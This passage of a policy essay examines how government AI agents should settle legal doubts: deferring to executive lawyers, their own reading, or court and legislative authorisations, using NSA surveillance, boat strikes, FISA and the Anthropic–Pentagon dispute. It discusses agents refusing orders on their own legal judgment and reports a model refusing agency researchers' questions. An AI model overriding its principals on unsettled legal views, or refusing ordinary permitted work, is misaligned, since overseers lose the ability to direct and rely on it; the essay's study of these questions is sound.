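An AI agent running the NSA's computers on 11 March would have had to choose between two executive opinions. It would have stopped if it followed the Justice Department and continued if it followed the president, as section 7 of the 2025 order requires of employees. Bush gave way because he could not risk losing the people who objected, and an office staffed by agents that accepted his reading of the law would not have put him under that pressure.

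No court ever finally decided whether the programme was lawful. Two district judges ruled against the government after the *New York Times* exposed it in 2005. Appeal courts threw out both rulings, one because the plaintiffs could not prove that the NSA had listened to them, and the other because the government was immune from the suit.

### An opinion on killing suspected smugglers

OLC has also supplied the legal basis for a recent use of lethal force. In September 2025 the US military began destroying boats in the Caribbean, and later in the Pacific, that the administration said were carrying drugs. The strikes had killed more than 100 people by the end of the year. Congress had not authorised them, but OLC had written a classified opinion supporting them. According to press accounts, OLC reasoned that the United States was in an armed conflict with drug cartels, that the boats were military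 targets because their cargo funded the cartels' violence, and that troops who took part would not be liable to prosecution.

The administration argues that the cartels are heavily armed, that it has designated several of them as terrorist organisations, and that their drugs kill tens of thousands of Americans a year. It can also cite earlier OLC opinions, under presidents of both parties, that allow a president to order limited uses of force without a congressional vote. Critics, including many former military lawyers, reply that selling drugs is a crime, not an armed attack. If there is no war, soldiers who kill suspects who threaten nobody commit murder. For decades, the Coast Guard had stopped such boats and arrested their crews. Press accounts report that the senior lawyer at the military command for the region doubted that the strikes were lawful, and that more senior officials overruled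 him.

An agent that deferred to OLC would have helped carry out every strike. The strongest reason to stop came during the first attack, on 2 September, when a second strike killed two survivors in the water with the wreckage. The Defense Department's manual on the law of war gives an order to fire on shipwrecked people as an example of one so clearly illegal that troops must refuse it. Officials defended the second strike as an attempt to destroy what was left of the boat. Whether an agent would have refused depends on how it judged the facts, but it could have refused without rejecting OLC's theory about the cartels.

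### Three ways to settle a legal doubt

A law-following agent needs a rule for doubtful cases. It could defer to the executive's opinions, rely on its own reading of the law, or predict what a court would hold.

Having an agent defer to the government's lawyers has advantages. The government takes one position instead of thousands, an identifiable lawyer is accountable for it, and the agent behaves much as a conscientious junior employee would. But the events of 2002 and 2004 show that a few lawyers working in secret, under pressure from the White House, can produce an opinion that approves an unlawful act. If an agent must defer to such opinions, whoever controls the lawyers has something close to an override.

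An agent that relied on its own reading of the law would not be misled by bad legal opinions, but O'Keefe and colleagues warn that it might reach radically unorthodox conclusions and disrupt the legal system by acting on them. It might also face questions to which the law has no determinate answer. In a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, O'Keefe writes that the law will always have gaps because nobody can agree in advance on a rule for every situation, and he calls this a significant limitation of his proposal. An agent's reading also comes from its training, so the company that trained it would gain some influence over what the government may do.

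O'Keefe and colleagues find the third approach more intuitively appealing because it ties the agent to a human institution whose job is to settle legal disputes. Federal judges already do something similar when they have to apply state law and the state's own decisions leave the answer unclear. They make an "Erie guess", named after a 1938 Supreme Court case, about how the state's highest court would rule.

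The main weakness of predicting court rulings is that many of the rules that bind the executive are unlikely ever to reach a judge. Nobody may have standing to sue, the facts may be secret, or the courts may leave the question to the elected branches. If the agent predicts only whether a court would stop an act, it will treat everything that escapes review as permitted. It would have continued the NSA's surveillance, since no court finally stopped it. The agent should instead predict what a court would hold if it had to decide the merits. But judges have decided few such questions, so the agent will again rely largely on its own reading of the law.

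The three approaches would probably have led to different results in the three cases.

| Rule for the agent | Waterboarding, August 2002 | Surveillance, 11 March 2004 | First strike on a boat, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defer to executive opinions | Comply | Comply if the president's view prevails, refuse if the Justice Department's does | Comply |
| Use its own reading | Probably refuse | Probably refuse | Depends on whether it finds an armed conflict |
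| Predict a ruling on the merits | Probably refuse | Uncertain | Uncertain |

Whichever approach the agent takes, it also needs to know how likely an act must be to be unlawful before it refuses. Let *p* be the probability that the act is unlawful, *H* the harm of carrying out an unlawful act and *D* the harm of refusing a lawful one. Refusing causes less expected harm when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*D*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *D*/(*D* + *H*). If a wrongful act would do nine times as much harm as a wrongful refusal, the agent should refuse once *p* exceeds 10%. If the two would be equally harmful, the threshold is 50%. Torture cannot be undone, so the threshold for an interrogation should be low. It can be higher for a tax assessment that a court could correct. The rule is weak because somebody has to set *H* and *D*. An executive that could declare every refusal a threat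 to soldiers' lives could inflate *D* and push the threshold close to 100%.

German law offers a compromise between deference and independent judgment. A federal civil servant who doubts that an order is lawful must raise the doubt with a superior and, if the superior insists, with the next superior up. If that person confirms the order, which the civil servant can demand in writing, the civil servant must carry it out but bears no responsibility for it. Neither the duty nor the protection applies to acts that violate human dignity or that the civil servant can recognise as an offence. An AI agent that worked this way would accept official opinions on most disputed questions, leave a signed record each time, and still refuse to torture anyone. It would not stop a president whose lawyers made an offence hard to recognise, as Yoo tried to do in 2002.

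### Whether Congress may require an agent to reject the president's reading

The executive branch's legal opinions would matter less if Congress required AI agents to refuse orders that rest on bad ones. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether such a law would intrude on the president's authority to interpret the law for the executive branch.

The best argument for the president starts from the fact that executive officials must interpret the Constitution. *The Practice of Executive Constitutionalism* (Clarke and Epps 2025) traces this duty partly to the oath that the president and all executive officers take. Scholars disagree about whether the president must always accept the courts' interpretation, but few deny that he must form his own. The Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president must be able to control those who exercise executive power. If Congress could fill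 the departments with agents that followed someone else's reading of the law, the president would no longer have the means to carry out his duty to execute the laws.

Presidents are also sometimes right that a statute is unconstitutional. Bush and Obama both refused to comply with the 2002 law on the passports of citizens born in Jerusalem, and the Supreme Court struck it down in *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* in 2015. If an AI agent issuing passports had put the statute above the president's opinion, it would have enforced an unconstitutional law for thirteen years.

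On the other side, Congress pays for the government's AI and makes the rules for the armed forces, and nothing in the Constitution entitles a president to software that does whatever he believes is legal. If an AI agent refuses his order, the president can still publish his legal opinion, defend it in court and find a human official to act on it. Congress already protects federal employees who refuse orders to break the law, and it punishes soldiers who carry out plainly criminal orders. *Kendall v. United States* also supports Congress, because it held that the president cannot release an official from a clear statutory duty.

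The argument for Congress weakens as automation advances. If AI agents refuse a president's order, he loses only a convenience as long as he can turn to a human official, but when few human officials are left, he loses the ability to act on his interpretation of the law at all. Congress therefore has the strongest case when it requires agents to refuse acts that a valid statute clearly forbids, such as torture, and the weakest when the dispute concerns the president's own constitutional powers. In their conversation, Rozenshtein told Goldsmith that he was unsure how far the Constitution lets Congress go and whether Congress would have the political will.

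Congress could also regulate OLC's opinions. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether OLC needs reform to prevent biased opinions from clearing harmful uses of AI, and which reforms the Constitution permits. *Weaponizing the Office of Legal Counsel* (Berman 2021) considers reforms that the executive could adopt and others that would need legislation. One modest law would bar AI agents from relying on any opinion that the government had not disclosed to designated members of Congress. The president could still interpret the law for AI agents, but not in complete secrecy. Later heads of OLC could also more easily find errors like those Goldsmith found in Yoo's surveillance opinion.

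### Anthropic and "all lawful purposes"

A 2026 dispute between the US Defense Department and Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, showed how much can depend on who decides what is lawful. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025. The department later wanted access to the models for all lawful purposes. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the company asked for assurances that the department would not use them for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports that in February 2026 Anthropic rejected a demand from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to drop these limits.

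A law-following agent could accept the department's term, "all lawful purposes", because it would do anything lawful. Anthropic was asking for more than obedience to law, because no federal statute bans fully autonomous weapons and some large-scale analysis of Americans' data is legal. But the term leaves open who decides what is lawful. Within the executive branch, the department's lawyers, OLC and finally the president decide, so in practice the term covers whatever they approve, which in 2001 would have included the NSA's warrantless surveillance.

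On 3 March 2026 Hegseth declared Anthropic a risk to the department's supply chain under two statutes. The designations allowed him to bar its products from the department and from defence contractors' work for the department. Governments normally use this label for companies with ties to foreign adversaries. Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts and got opposite results.

In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down and permanently blocked the designation under the first statute, which concerns sabotage by an "adversary". She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public statements.

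On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The second statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, covers manipulation by "any person", and the majority held that it does not require hostile intent. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's account of the ruling, explains that the judges asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable and read ambiguities in the government's favour because national security was at stake. The judges relied on two incidents. Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and Anthropic had objected that a possible operation would breach its terms. The department feared that a refusal during a military operation could cost lives.

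The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could tamper with a model already installed on the department's systems. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority found it enough that the company trained the model and could in theory send updates. The firm adds that Anthropic had since resolved the refusals. The department had not followed the procedure the statute requires before a designation, but the court treated this as harmless error. The majority found no retaliation because, in its view, Hegseth had acted over a contract term, not Anthropic's public advocacy. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, reading the second statute, like the first, as requiring malicious intent.

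On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing in its petition that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026), and the court had not decided as of 20 November. Morse thinks the court will probably agree to the request, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

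The department was moving rapidly to other suppliers before the litigation ended, as *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) described in September.

### The case against letting suppliers decide

Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, made the government's case on television on 20 November. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic's terms forbade using its software to manage battles or develop weapons. The department's supply chain consists largely of companies that develop weapons, so in his view a supplier that will not let them use its product is a risk to that chain.

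A broader democratic argument supports him. Voters elect the president and the Congress that makes the laws and funds the armed forces, but they don't elect Anthropic's executives. A company that makes missiles doesn't choose the targets. If suppliers could decide which lawful operations their products support, they would help set military policy without a public mandate, and a company with worse values than Anthropic's could use the same power for worse ends.

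This argument is strong against a supplier that imposes its own policies on lawful operations, but much weaker against one whose product refuses to break the law, because there elected legislators have already decided the matter. It also does not explain why the department needed to designate Anthropic a risk when it could have bought from a competitor. The government answers that contractors might build Claude into systems the department depends on, and the appeals court accepted that this concern was reasonable.

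### Limits in a contract and limits in a statute

OpenAI kept its business with the department and says it has similar limits. Its statement of 8 July 2026, quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026), lists three uses that its contracts exclude: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons systems and "high-stakes automated decisions". The contract wording OpenAI published in February was less absolute. It allowed all lawful purposes and barred the department from using the models to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The department writes its own policy on autonomous weapons, so if it dropped the requirement for human control and no statute or regulation imposed one, that version of the limit would no longer apply, even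 without OpenAI's agreement.

Even a limit with no such opening depends on the company to enforce it. The company may give way to keep a large customer, and it may never learn how the government uses its model on a classified network. The people the limit protects usually cannot sue, because they are not parties to the contract. The government can also switch suppliers. After Anthropic refused to drop its limits, the department bought AI from companies whose terms it could accept. Anthropic lost its defence business and, by its own estimate, billions of dollars in sales, a loss that every other supplier could see.

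Contracts do have the advantage that a company can write a limit into them long before Congress agrees on one. Anthropic's refusal also made public a disagreement about military AI that the two sides might otherwise have settled in private.

A statute would bind every supplier and the department, so a company could not win a contract by offering a more obedient model. Tech Policy Press' *Trump's Anthropic Ban Is Lawless* calls on Congress to respond to the ban with legislation, and OpenAI says it supports laws on the highest-risk military uses. Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully* argues more generally that rules which depend on the executive's cooperation will not outlast a change of government. It cites President Biden's executive order on AI, which Trump revoked in his first week back in office.

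A statute that merely repeated the words "all lawful purposes" would let the executive's lawyers decide what they mean, so Congress would have to specify whose interpretation the agent follows. It would also have to address the September ruling, under which a model that might decline a task can be a security risk even if its maker means no harm. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the government could now use the supply-chain law against other American companies whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs. The judges did not consider a model that refuses only unlawful orders. But a defense secretary who believed an order was lawful would regard the model's refusal as a malfunction, and a court applying the same deferential test might accept that view. Congress could prevent this by providing that a refusal the law requires is never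 a supply-chain risk.

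## Authorizations issued by courts

Congress could take these decisions away from the executive's lawyers by requiring an AI agent to wait for a judge's approval before it does certain things. President Palmer can dismiss her defense secretary but not a federal judge, who normally serves for life unless Congress removes them. But a judge can approve only what some law already allows, and often knows only what the government chooses to reveal.

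### What a court can lawfully issue

A court, like a king, cannot set a statute aside because it is inconvenient. It can authorize an act only when the law lets it. For example, legislatures let judges issue search warrants, and the Fourth Amendment requires probable cause, a sworn statement and a specific description of the place and the items sought. A law-following agent can accept such a warrant. No American statute lets a judge issue a warrant to kill a political rival, so Palmer could not get one to kill Senator Stephens.

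An AI agent that accepted any document headed "warrant" would let the executive authorise itself, because executive officials sign some warrants. In *Coolidge v. New Hampshire* (1971), a state attorney general had signed a search warrant in a murder investigation he was leading, as state law then allowed. The Supreme Court held the warrant invalid because a neutral magistrate had not issued it. US immigration officers still sign "administrative warrants", which let them arrest people, but courts have generally not accepted these as permission to force entry to a home. In January 2026 whistleblowers disclosed a memo in which an immigration agency told officers they could enter homes on such a document to arrest someone with a final deportation order.

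The agent does not need to re-decide every application that a court has approved. A police officer may normally rely on a judge's warrant, but in *Groh v. Ramirez* (2004) the Supreme Court denied immunity to an officer whose warrant did not list the items he was looking for. A sensible agent would check that the warrant is genuine and covers the planned search. It would refuse if the warrant were obviously defective or if it had information showing that the sworn statements behind the warrant were false.

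A court can also issue a declaratory judgment, which settles a legal question between two parties without ordering either to do anything. If a court declared that a statute let the tax authority share certain records with the police, an agent would lose its reason to withhold them. A court that finds a statute unconstitutional usually forbids particular officials to enforce it. The statute remains enacted, and a higher court may make it enforceable again, so the agent should obey the order without treating the statute as repealed.

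### Why a federal court cannot give general advice

A department cannot ask a federal judge whether its AI agents may, in general, carry out some plan. The Constitution limits federal courts to deciding "Cases" and "Controversies", so they do not give advisory opinions. They have refused to do so since 1793, when Thomas Jefferson, the secretary of state, sent the justices of the Supreme Court 29 legal questions about what neutrality required of the United States in the war between Britain and France, and the justices declined to answer.

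Courts can issue warrants despite this rule, even though only the government appears, because the judge applies a statute to a particular search and the target may be able to challenge the search later. Congress went further in section 702 of FISA, which covers surveillance of foreigners abroad. The surveillance court reviews the government's rules for choosing targets and handling Americans' information, but not each target. Walton (2013), writing to the Senate as the court's presiding judge, explained that the court normally has 30 days to check these rules against the statute and the Fourth Amendment. If it finds a defect, the government must correct it within 30 days or stop the surveillance. In *United States v. Muhtorov* (2021), an appeals court rejected the argument that such rulings are advisory opinions.

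Congress could probably let a court review the standing instructions of a class of government AI agents in the same way, if it gave the court a legal standard to apply and made the ruling binding. Without such a procedure, an agent facing a new question would have to rely on lawyers or on its own prediction of how a court would rule. Courts need not be limited in this way, since the highest courts of Massachusetts and Canada answer legal questions from their governments.

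### The surveillance court's approval rate

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court is the best American evidence of how judges restrain a secretive executive. The chief justice chooses its eleven members from the district courts, and they take turns on duty in Washington. To eavesdrop on someone inside the country for intelligence purposes, the government must usually show the court probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent.

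The court's early record looks like automatic approval. *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act Court Orders 1979-2022*, a table by the privacy group EPIC, lists about 15,000 applications between 1979 and 2002 and no rejections. In 1997 the court did decline to approve one application as written. In 2002 it narrowed two, but the government appealed and won.

Recent figures depend on whether one counts proposed or final applications. The government first sends the court a proposed application and may rewrite or withdraw it after hearing the judge's concerns. The older figures include only the final versions. The Department of Justice (2026) reported both counts for 2025. Judges granted 157 of 257 proposed applications as submitted, modified 82, denied 15 in part and denied three in full. The court approved all 250 final applications for electronic surveillance.

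| Applications counted | Number | Modified | Denied in whole or part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003, final | 1,727 | 79 | 4 |
| 2017, proposed | 1,372 | 353 | 71 |
| 2023, proposed | 363 | 78 | 14 |
| 2025, proposed | 257 | 82 | 18 |
| 2025, final, for electronic surveillance | 250 | 8 | 0 |

Walton defended the court by arguing that the final figures leave out most of its work. A staff lawyer questions the government about each proposed application and writes an analysis of its weaknesses. The judge may then ask for more facts, shorten the surveillance or demand reports on it. Walton added that ordinary criminal courts refuse even less often. They turned down five of 13,593 wiretap requests between 2008 and 2012.

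The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court later reported in a letter that 24.4% of matters over three months in 2013 had changed substantively. According to Law360, Judge James Boasberg, who served on the court, gave a similar figure of about one in five and denied that the court was a rubber stamp. The legal scholar Stephen Vladeck told CIO, a technology magazine, that the 24.4% figure was "practically useless" unless one knew what the judges had changed.

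Vladeck is right that the approval rate alone proves little. Suppose the government's lawyers screen applications so well that only one in a hundred is unlawful. A perfect court would approve 99%, but so would a careless court that refused one in a hundred at random. A better test is how the court responded when the government presented a doubtful legal theory or a false account of the facts.

### The phone records

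In 2006, the government asked the court to accept a doubtful reading of Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let it obtain business records "relevant" to an authorised terrorism investigation. The NSA wanted records of nearly all Americans' phone calls, showing who called whom and when but not what they said. It argued that the whole collection was relevant because searching it might reveal a terrorist's contacts.

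The court agreed in May 2006. The application relied heavily on a 2004 opinion of the same court, according to a later report by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), a federal watchdog. No opposing lawyer took part. The ACLU of Texas, an affiliate of the civil liberties group that later sued, argues that the judges therefore did not consider some of the main objections until years later.

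The judges renewed the programme about every 90 days but published no explanation until after Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked an order in 2013. That August, Judge Claire Eagan wrote an opinion defending the court's approvals, and the court released it in September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FISA court defends NSA surveillance decisions* (2013).

The American Civil Liberties Union challenged the programme in an ordinary court and won on appeal in May 2015. Judge Lynch wrote for the court in *ACLU et al v Clapper* that the programme "exceeds the scope of what Congress has authorized". According to the Congressional Research Service's summary, the court held that the plaintiffs could sue, that Congress had not ruled out judicial review, and that the government had failed to show that the bulk records were relevant to an investigation. Justia's *ACLU v. Clapper* (2015) notes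 that the judges did not decide whether the programme was constitutional and left the lower court to reconsider an injunction.

In June Congress replaced bulk collection with a narrower system. Judge Michael Mosman of the surveillance court then allowed the old programme to run for a six-month transition, and said the appeals court's reading did not bind him.

An AI agent that accepted the surveillance court's orders would have collected the records for nine years. It would have had few grounds to refuse, because the judges had approved the programme and most lawyers did not know it existed. A court can therefore give a mistaken legal theory more authority than the executive's own lawyers can. But the system eventually corrected the error, after a leak let people outside the government bring a case with lawyers on both sides.

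The same 2015 law requires the surveillance court to appoint an outside lawyer or expert to assist it when an application raises a new or important question of law, unless the court finds that inappropriate. A court that reviewed AI operations would need such help even more. Rozenshtein thinks judges do not yet understand AI well enough, and suggests training them and giving them access to court-appointed experts.

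The NSA also broke the court's rules for the programme. The orders let analysts search the database only for numbers they had reason to link to terrorism. In early 2009 the government admitted that the agency had been checking each day's incoming records against a list of 17,835 numbers, only 1,935 of which met that standard. Walton, who was handling the case, wrote that this part of the safeguards had "never functioned effectively". He made the agency seek approval for individual searches until it fixed the problem.

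A law-following agent might have prevented this violation. The judges could not see what the NSA's computers were doing, but an agent running the searches would have had both the order and the list of numbers. It could have refused to search unapproved numbers from the first day. A court's conditions would be more effective if the software carrying out its order also enforced them.

### The Carter Page applications

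The government misled the surveillance court about facts in the case of Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign whom the FBI suspected of working with Russia. One judge approved surveillance of him in October 2016, and three others approved renewals in 2017.

In December 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general, Michael Horowitz, reported 17 significant errors or omissions across the four applications. The FBI did not tell the judges that Page had been an approved contact of another US agency and had told it about some of his dealings with Russian intelligence officers. It also did not tell them that a main source for its allegations had contradicted the reports the FBI relied on. An FBI lawyer altered an email to say that Page was "not a source" for the other agency and later pleaded guilty to making a false statement. Horowitz found no documents or testimony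 showing that political bias had caused the FBI to open the investigation, but he found the explanations for the errors unsatisfactory. The department later conceded that it had lacked probable cause for at least the last two applications.

Horowitz then examined 29 other applications. The FBI could produce supporting files for 25 of them, and he found errors in all 25, though the department later judged nearly all the errors minor.

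All four judges who approved the surveillance of Page were independent of the president. Their independence did not help them detect what the FBI left out, and no lawyer for Page was there to tell them. Palmer could not get a warrant to kill Stephens, but she might get one to read his messages if her officials claimed that he worked for a foreign power. A law-following agent drafting the application would have to disclose the facts that helped Stephens, because the law forbids deceiving a court. This would protect him much less if humans controlled what the agent read.

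AI could also increase the court's workload. Staff lawyers can question the government closely about 257 proposals a year. If obedient agents drafted 25,000 plausible applications, the court would have to hire many more people, rely on AI to review the applications, or stop examining them closely.

### Surveillance before approval

FISA also lets the attorney general start emergency surveillance before a judge approves it. The attorney general must reasonably find that there is no time to get an order and that the facts would justify one. The attorney general must also inform a judge at once and submit a full application within seven days. Congress originally allowed 24 hours and extended the limit twice after the attacks of September 2001. If the judge denies the application, surveillance must stop, and the government generally may not use or disclose what it learned.

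This lets an official whom the president can dismiss authorize an override, but only for one type of act and for a short time. An agent could check whether someone had informed the judge, and stop by itself when the seven days ran out. The delay before court review does limited damage if the emergency was real or if the government can be made to discard what it heard. A week of surveillance of an opponent's campaign shortly before an election would be harder to undo, and review seven days after a killing would be worthless.

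### Britain's double lock

Britain normally requires two approvals before its most intrusive surveillance can begin, an arrangement known as the double lock. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister decides whether to issue a warrant to intercept someone's communications, and a judicial commissioner, who must have held high judicial office, then decides whether to approve it. The prime minister must also approve a warrant to intercept a member of Parliament's communications.

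The prime minister can replace a minister who refuses but cannot freely dismiss a commissioner. Commissioners serve three-year terms, and early removal generally needs a vote of both Houses of Parliament. In the earlier example, adding one key-holder of this kind cut a leader's chance of getting consent from 89% to 18%.

Real commissioners are probably a weaker check than the 18% figure suggests. They work from much the same file as the minister and apply the principles of judicial review, so they assess whether a decision was lawful and reasonable rather than whether they would have made it themselves. But they must carefully consider necessity, proportionality and privacy. In an urgent case the minister may act first, and a commissioner must decide within three working days. If a commissioner refuses, the minister may usually ask the head of the commissioners' office to reconsider.

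The double lock also depends on agencies being honest when they apply for warrants. In 2023 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about British surveillance, found that the security service MI5 had held people's data for years in breach of the required safeguards. MI5 had failed to disclose the problem when it applied for warrants, and the home secretary had not made adequate enquiries. The tribunal ruled that some of the resulting warrants were unlawful.

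Section 7 of the Intelligence Services Act 1994 lets a secretary of state, usually the foreign secretary, authorize acts outside the British Islands and so remove any criminal or civil liability for them in the United Kingdom. Its text does not exclude any crime, including murder. The minister must be satisfied that the acts are necessary for the work of the overseas intelligence services and that their likely consequences are reasonable. An authorization can cover a whole class of acts and lasts up to six months, after which the minister may renew it. No judge has to approve it, though the commissioners' office inspects its use afterwards.

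A section 7 authorization is valid in British law because Parliament granted the power to issue it. A law-following agent that considered only British law would have no ground to refuse an act within the authorization's terms, even if the act were a crime in the country where it took place. It would have a reason to refuse only if it also followed foreign or international law. Section 7 would not let a prime minister have a rival killed in London, but the main legal barrier to killing one abroad would be the authorizing minister's own judgment of what was reasonable. The legal check on the agent could therefore be strong when it was asked to read a politician's messages but weak when it was asked to do something worse overseas.

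### One judge and every agent

Courts can also have too much power over government AI. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that one district judge could change the behaviour of every agent, and they expect pressure on judges to grow as agents do more important work.

They cite the three-judge courts that Congress created for certain election cases as a precedent for their proposed randomly drawn panels, though they do not specify the size of their own panel. Suppose one judge in five holds an unusual view. A single judge drawn at random would adopt it 20% of the time, and a majority of a random panel of three would adopt it about 10% of the time. If 60% of judges shared a mistaken view, however, the panel would adopt it about 65% of the time, so a panel protects against eccentric judges better than against common errors.

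Assigning cases to judges at random may matter more than the number of judges. In some parts of the United States, one judge hears nearly every civil case filed at a particular courthouse, so a plaintiff who files there can be almost certain who will decide the case. Under that system, the government might need only one sympathetic judge in the whole country to authorize an override.

*Trump v. CASA*, which the Supreme Court decided in June 2025, reduces the problem but does not remove it. Several district judges had issued nationwide injunctions against Trump's order denying citizenship to some children born in the United States. The Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that federal judges probably lack the power to issue such universal injunctions, and that an injunction may go no further than needed to give the plaintiffs complete relief. The Court did not rule out class actions,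 and within two weeks a judge in New Hampshire had blocked the same order for a nationwide class of children. The Court also left open whether judges may set aside a federal regulation for everyone.

An AI agent could easily undo this limit. If a judge forbade the government to deport one plaintiff and explained why the policy was illegal, the agent might be convinced and refuse to deport anyone under it. The judge would then have more influence over the agent than the law gives judges over officials. A district judge's decision does not bind other judges, and the government may usually argue the same point again in another case. The agent should therefore obey the order for the people it covers and treat the reasoning as one opinion among others. It should give appeals court rulings much more weight within their regions, and follow the Supreme Court's rulings everywhere.

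Congress could also make it easier for courts to stop agents than to clear them to act. In the existing three-judge courts, one judge may issue a temporary order to prevent irreparable damage, which lasts until the panel can hear the request for a longer one. If a court for AI disputes worked this way, one mistaken judge could delay a lawful programme for some days but could not alone clear agents to start an unlawful one.

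### Orders that officials disobey

None of this helps if the executive ignores the courts. In July 2025 the *Washington Post* examined 165 lawsuits in which judges had ruled against the Trump administration and found that in 57 of them the administration was accused of defying or frustrating the rulings. Some of the accusations concerned delay or incomplete information rather than open refusal.

In January 2026 Patrick Schiltz, the chief federal judge in Minnesota, listed 96 orders that the immigration agency ICE had violated in 74 cases that month. Many of the orders required ICE to release someone or hold a hearing by a deadline. In February the Justice Department told a judge in New Jersey that a review of about 550 immigration cases since early December had found more than 50 violations, which it called unintentional.

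Some of the failures look like disorder rather than defiance. A government lawyer in Minnesota, overwhelmed by cases, told a judge that getting ICE to comply was like pulling teeth. But disobedience can also benefit the government, because a detainee may already be in another state or country by the time a judge learns of the violation.

Courts have limited means to enforce their orders. They can fine or jail people for contempt, but the marshals who would make an arrest belong to the Justice Department, and a president can pardon criminal contempt. In March 2025 Judge Boasberg told the government to turn back planes carrying Venezuelan deportees to El Salvador, but the planes went on. He found probable cause to consider criminal contempt charges, but the government appealed, and the appeals court halted the inquiry more than once. The government argued, among other things, that his written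 order had not repeated the spoken instruction about the planes.

### Agents that obey courts directly

In their 2026 research agenda, O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether AI in the executive branch could comply with court orders automatically. A court would publish a digitally signed order, and the AI agents responsible for the matter would verify the signature, identify the people and actions covered, and stop those actions. An agent scheduling deportation flights would take a protected detainee off the list without waiting for a supervisor to forward an email. This would prevent much of the clerical noncompliance that judges found in Minnesota and New Jersey.

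The design has to make court orders bind the AI agent itself. O'Keefe et al. (2025) note that an injunction against an official changes little for an AI henchman, which would obey only to keep its principal from being held in contempt. A law-following agent would treat the order as binding on its own conduct. American law already requires officials to obey an injunction they think is mistaken until a court suspends or reverses it, and the agent should do the same. It would then avoid the position of General Cadwalader, who in 1861 had to choose between Lincoln's order and the chief justice's.

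Some orders would still be hard to carry out, because an agent would need to know which of a judge's words are binding and whom it could ask for clarification, as the dispute over Boasberg's spoken instruction shows. Orders to stop are safer to automate than orders to act. A forged order to stop would interrupt government work until someone noticed, but a forged order to release prisoners or transfer money could do lasting harm. A statute could therefore have agents stop as soon as they verify an order to stop, but confirm with the court before taking any new action that an order requires.

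Obedience to courts cannot replace an agent's own refusal to break the law. A judge acts only when someone brings a case, and nobody outside Palmer's circle knew of the attack on Stephens's bus before Tuesday. Official secrecy would also make it hard for a court to learn whether an agent had obeyed its order. O'Keefe and colleagues list, among unsolved problems, how judges could get accurate information about the government's use of AI. Congress could require agents to report directly to the judge who issued an order, as the surveillance court already requires of officials in some cases.

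## Authorizations issued by legislatures

Unlike a judge, a legislature can change the law. If Congress repealed a statute that barred the tax authority from giving the police certain records, the authority's AI agent would hand over those records without an override. Anyone could read the new law and see who voted for it.

A president with an override can act in secret and against one person. But Congress publishes its laws, and the Constitution forbids it to pass bills of attainder, which are laws that punish particular people without a trial, so even a unanimous Congress could not validly authorise President Palmer to kill Senator Stephens. However, Congress often gives officials the power to decide when a law applies, and a law like that would be much more useful to Palmer.

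### Statutes that delegate the decision

Since 2005 the secretary of homeland security has been able to waive "all legal requirements" that, in the secretary's "sole discretion", stand in the way of building border barriers quickly. A waiver takes effect when the government publishes it. Opponents can challenge it only on constitutional grounds and only within 60 days. Secretaries under presidents of both parties have used the power, and in October 2023 the Biden administration waived 26 federal laws for barriers in one Texas county.

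An AI agent planning a barrier's route might stop because the work would destroy a protected species' habitat. Once the secretary published a waiver, the agent would continue, rightly, because the waiver is valid. In 1689 Parliament also left room for exceptions that a statute allowed, but this clause lets the secretary waive nearly every statute at once. That is almost an override, since one official whom the president can dismiss decides and the agent obeys. It is less dangerous than a general override only because it applies to a single subject and the secretary has to publish each use.

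The Constitution sets some limit on such delegation. In *Clinton v. City of New York* (1998), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let presidents cancel individual spending items after signing them, because doing so amounted to amending statutes. Lower courts have nevertheless upheld the border waivers.

### The National Emergencies Act and *INS v. Chadha*

A president can activate many more delegated emergency powers by declaring a national emergency. In *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*, Goitein (2025) counts 137 statutory provisions that a declaration unlocks. They include powers to shut down or take over communications facilities, freeze Americans' assets without a judge's approval and control domestic transport. Other emergency laws don't require such a declaration. The Insurrection Act, for example, lets presidents use troops against unrest at home. The Yale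 Journal on Regulation gives a broader count of roughly 150 emergency provisions.

Congress tried to control these powers with the National Emergencies Act of 1976. Little recounts that a Senate committee had found four forgotten emergencies still in effect, including one that Franklin Roosevelt declared during the bank failures of 1933. The Act ended all four. Healy (2024) told a Senate committee that the Act also required presidents to declare an emergency formally and name the statutory powers they meant to use. An emergency now lapses after a year unless the president renews it.

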